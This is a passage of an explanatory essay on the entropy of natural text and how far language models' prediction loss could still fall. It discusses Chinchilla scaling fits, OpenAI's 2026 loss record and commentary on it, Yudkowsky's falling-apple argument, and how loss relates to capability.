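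Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, looked for the lowest achievable loss by giving language models more and more context. Showing a good model more than 1,000 characters helps only if text has dependencies longer than that. On web pages, the loss of four models kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context tested. It also kept falling on Wikipedia, but seemed to level off on poetry.

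These results leave open Wolfgang Hilberg's conjecture that the entropy per character falls towards zero as the context grows. Nearly all of a predictor's long-run loss would then be headroom or loss due to learning. But Hilberg inferred from Shannon's data that the entropy shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of characters of context. At that rate it would drop tenfold between 100 and 10,000 characters, and the models' loss fell much more slowly.

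Three of the four models had almost identical losses beyond 1,000 characters. For three of the four, the average loss also matched the uncertainty implied by the model's own probabilities. Scheibner and colleagues note that closeness to the true entropy is only one possible explanation. On a pseudorandom sequence, for example, a predictor that always assigns probability one half to each bit misses all the structure, yet its loss is one bit per bit, exactly as its probabilities imply. Models with similar designs and training data could miss the same regularities while being perfectly calibrated.

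### The constant in the Chinchilla scaling law

Researchers have also tried to find the floor by extrapolating from networks of different sizes. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, fits the loss of a network with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens, by

$$\hat L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training. The constant $E$ is supposed to be the entropy of natural text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a value of about 1.69 nats per token, fitted to more than 400 models. A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so $E$ is about 2.44 bits per token.

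$E$ is the loss at which this type of network would stop improving, although the formula resembles the three-way split of the loss. If no network in the family can detect some regularity, the loss from missing it becomes part of $E$. On pseudorandom bits, for example, the fit would give an $E$ of one bit of loss per bit of data, far above the ideal predictor's loss.

The fitted value is also fragile. Suppose $x$ is the amount of computing power, relative to the smallest experiment, and compare

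$$1.7+0.8\,x^{-0.15}\qquad\text{and}\qquad1.5+x^{-0.105}.$$

For $x$ between 1 and 1,000, the two curves differ by at most about 0.02 nats, but in the limit they are 0.2 nats apart, or 0.29 bits per token. Over $10^{13}$ tokens, their estimates of the room for improvement differ by nearly three trillion bits.

Real data leave similar ambiguities. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for scaling laws that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard method's answer. These laws' estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that one of the Chinchilla paper's own fits did not match data they reconstructed from its plots. That fit's confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required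 over 600,000 experiments, but the researchers probably ran fewer than 500. The problem is worst at very large scales, where the constant $E$ dominates the formula (*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, 2026).

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its language models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor, so the field should track how good the compressors are. He measures this by log-perplexity, which is the average log loss per token, in natural logarithms (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The first column below gives the figures from the announcement, as overfeed.news (2026) reported them in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, and the second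 converts them to bits.

| Nats per token | Bits per token | Model or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.43 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 1.31 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 1.10 | Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.98 to 1.01 | Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the trend across 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats (0.03 bits) per token a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats (0.23 bits) a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The test data were code from OpenAI's own codebase that was kept out of training, so the figures aren't comparable with those for English.

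If the measurements are comparable, GPT-4 was at least 0.22 bits per token above the entropy rate of this code, because a later model did that much better. This is stronger evidence than any extrapolated constant, but it gives only an upper bound on the entropy rate. The recent linear trend cannot continue for long. At 0.156 nats a year, the loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in under five years, but code that people write is never completely predictable.

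Not all of the improvement counts as headroom in GPT-4 either, because headroom is the gap between two predictors on the same data. Later models may have trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, which would lower their loss on the test even if they learned no more from each token than GPT-4 did. Separating these effects would require training old and new designs on the same text and comparing their total losses from the first token on.

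Some observers doubt the size or meaning of the acceleration. A post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Its author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The post also raises the concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how newer models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens usually carry more bits each, so a change to longer tokens would tend to make the newer models look worse. Measuring loss per character would avoid the problem.

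In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then the gains from two years of research appeared in one model around March 2026. On this reading, the steep line after the bend reflects a backlog clearing and is little guide to the future rate. There are too few models after the bend to tell a backlog from a lasting acceleration. Anthropic also published a loss curve that falls over time, on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

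### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known argument that much better prediction is possible comes from *That Alien Message*, a 2008 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He imagines a civilisation of geniuses that receives a few frames of data from another universe and deduces a great deal about its physics. He concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one. On this view, human scientists extract only a tiny part of what they could learn from their observations.

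The argument is that three video frames can easily contain a million bits, while the program for a physical theory might take a few thousand. In principle each bit can halve the weight of the hypotheses that remain, so there seems to be more than enough data to pick out the right theory.

Critics reply that few of those bits are relevant to the question. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 post by the blogger titotal, works through the example and concludes that a few frames would not be enough. A short calculation supports this. A tenth of a second after its release, the apple has fallen about 5 centimetres and is moving at about a metre a second. At that speed, general relativity changes Newton's prediction by roughly one part in $10^{17}$, which shifts the apple by much less than the width of a proton, too little for any camera to detect.

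The frames therefore leave the odds between the two theories almost unchanged from the prior. If general relativity takes 1,000 more bits than Newton's theory on the reference machine, its relative weight is $2^{-1000}$ before the first frame and still about $2^{-1000}$ after the third. Yudkowsky's claim is true in the sense that the universal prior includes general relativity as a hypothesis, but the prior includes every computable theory before any frame is observed.

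Despite this ignorance, a predictor that has only Newton's theory loses no measurable number of bits on the pictures of the apple. Solomonoff's guarantee concerns predictions, and knowing the true theory doesn't improve them when both theories predict the same pictures. The theories do make different predictions for readings from atomic clocks in many different orbits. If general relativity saved 10 bits per reading, it would make up its 1,000-bit handicap after 100 readings.

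A large body of text is closer to the clocks than to the apple, because it contains measurements from every field of science. It also contains textbooks that explain the theories, so a predictor doesn't have to deduce relativity. We don't know how much the text implies that nobody has written down yet. Any such discovery would matter here only if it improved predictions of text, and most sentences don't depend on the laws of physics in any detail.

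### Regularities that are too hard to find

Even where the data determine the answer, finding it may be infeasible. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives an example. The internet may contain lists of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made such a list only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor each number to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky used this to argue that predicting text can require more intelligence than writing it, so the training objective still rewards improvement beyond human ability.

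The example also shows why the gap to Solomonoff induction can overstate how much practical predictors could improve. If the product has 600 digits, one of its factors has about 300, which take about 1,000 bits to write out. A predictor that can't factor the number loses nearly all of those bits, while the ideal predictor loses almost nothing once it has recognised the pattern. Encrypted text and pseudorandom sequences widen the gap further, and if the cryptography is secure, no fast predictor can close that part of it.

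*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, argues more generally against the idea that a sufficiently advanced AI could draw such conclusions almost instantly. In Yudkowsky's story, the geniuses have plenty of time to think between frames. Solomonoff induction has unlimited time, but no real search over programs does, so a better hypothesis can exist without anyone being able to find it.

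But we can't judge the average sentence from hard cases. Human scientists found Newton's laws and general relativity without trying every program, because partial theories already improved their predictions. Kepler's ellipses, for example, made predictions of the planets more accurate before anyone could explain them. Much of language can also be learned in steps that each improve prediction. A model that has learned only spelling predicts better than one that hasn't, and grammar helps further. Scheibner and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their own model. Its loss with short contexts soon approached its final value, while its loss with long contexts improved much more slowly. Gradient descent can follow these partial improvements, which are missing from the hidden parity rules that it fails to learn.

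OpenAI's figures are direct evidence that models could still get better at prediction as late as 2026, though perhaps only through better data. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI also says that letting a model reason in writing doesn't reduce its perplexity. This is weak evidence that the remaining loss doesn't come mainly from calculations a model could do with a little more time, since reasoning would probably help with those. It is weak because developers train models to reason towards correct answers, not towards the next words of somebody else's document.

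Nobody has measured how much of the remaining room for better prediction is within reach of feasible methods. The part that would require codebreaking is probably small in ordinary prose, because such text contains few keys, hashes or products of large primes. If the rest is large, it would consist of regularities that are too hard for present methods to have found but easier than codebreaking.

### How much ability does a bit buy?

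People who expect much from better prediction usually care about what a model can do, which average loss measures only indirectly. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a difficult problem, and a new model reduces the loss on those tokens from 10 bits to 1. The probability of the right answer rises from about one in a thousand to one half, yet the average loss falls by only 0.0009 bits per token. Better prediction of punctuation could reduce the average loss a hundred times as much without giving the model any useful ability.

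According to a summary by Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools, the people who built GPT-4.5 at OpenAI say that small improvements in loss can lead to disproportionately large changes in behaviour. The 2026 record fits this, since the model that began producing major mathematical results differs from GPT-4 in loss by only 0.22 bits per token.

However, that model also had new training after pretraining, which can matter a lot. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer.

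Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much models with public weights improve without better prediction. He compared reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Their scores rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75. The result hardly changed when he measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. Ivanov warns that it may not carry over to the leading companies' models. If it does, roughly half of recent progress came from using a given predictor better.

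Loss can also fall faster without a matching jump in measured ability. When OpenAI's loss began falling faster in early 2026, two capability indices, including Epoch's, stayed on trend. METR suggested on 5 December that this happened because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output tokens (reported in Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*). METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

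Kaplan writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which particular abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's expectation of transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 nats therefore rests on past correlations between loss and abilities, and no theory connects those last 0.1 bits per token to anything a model will be able to do.
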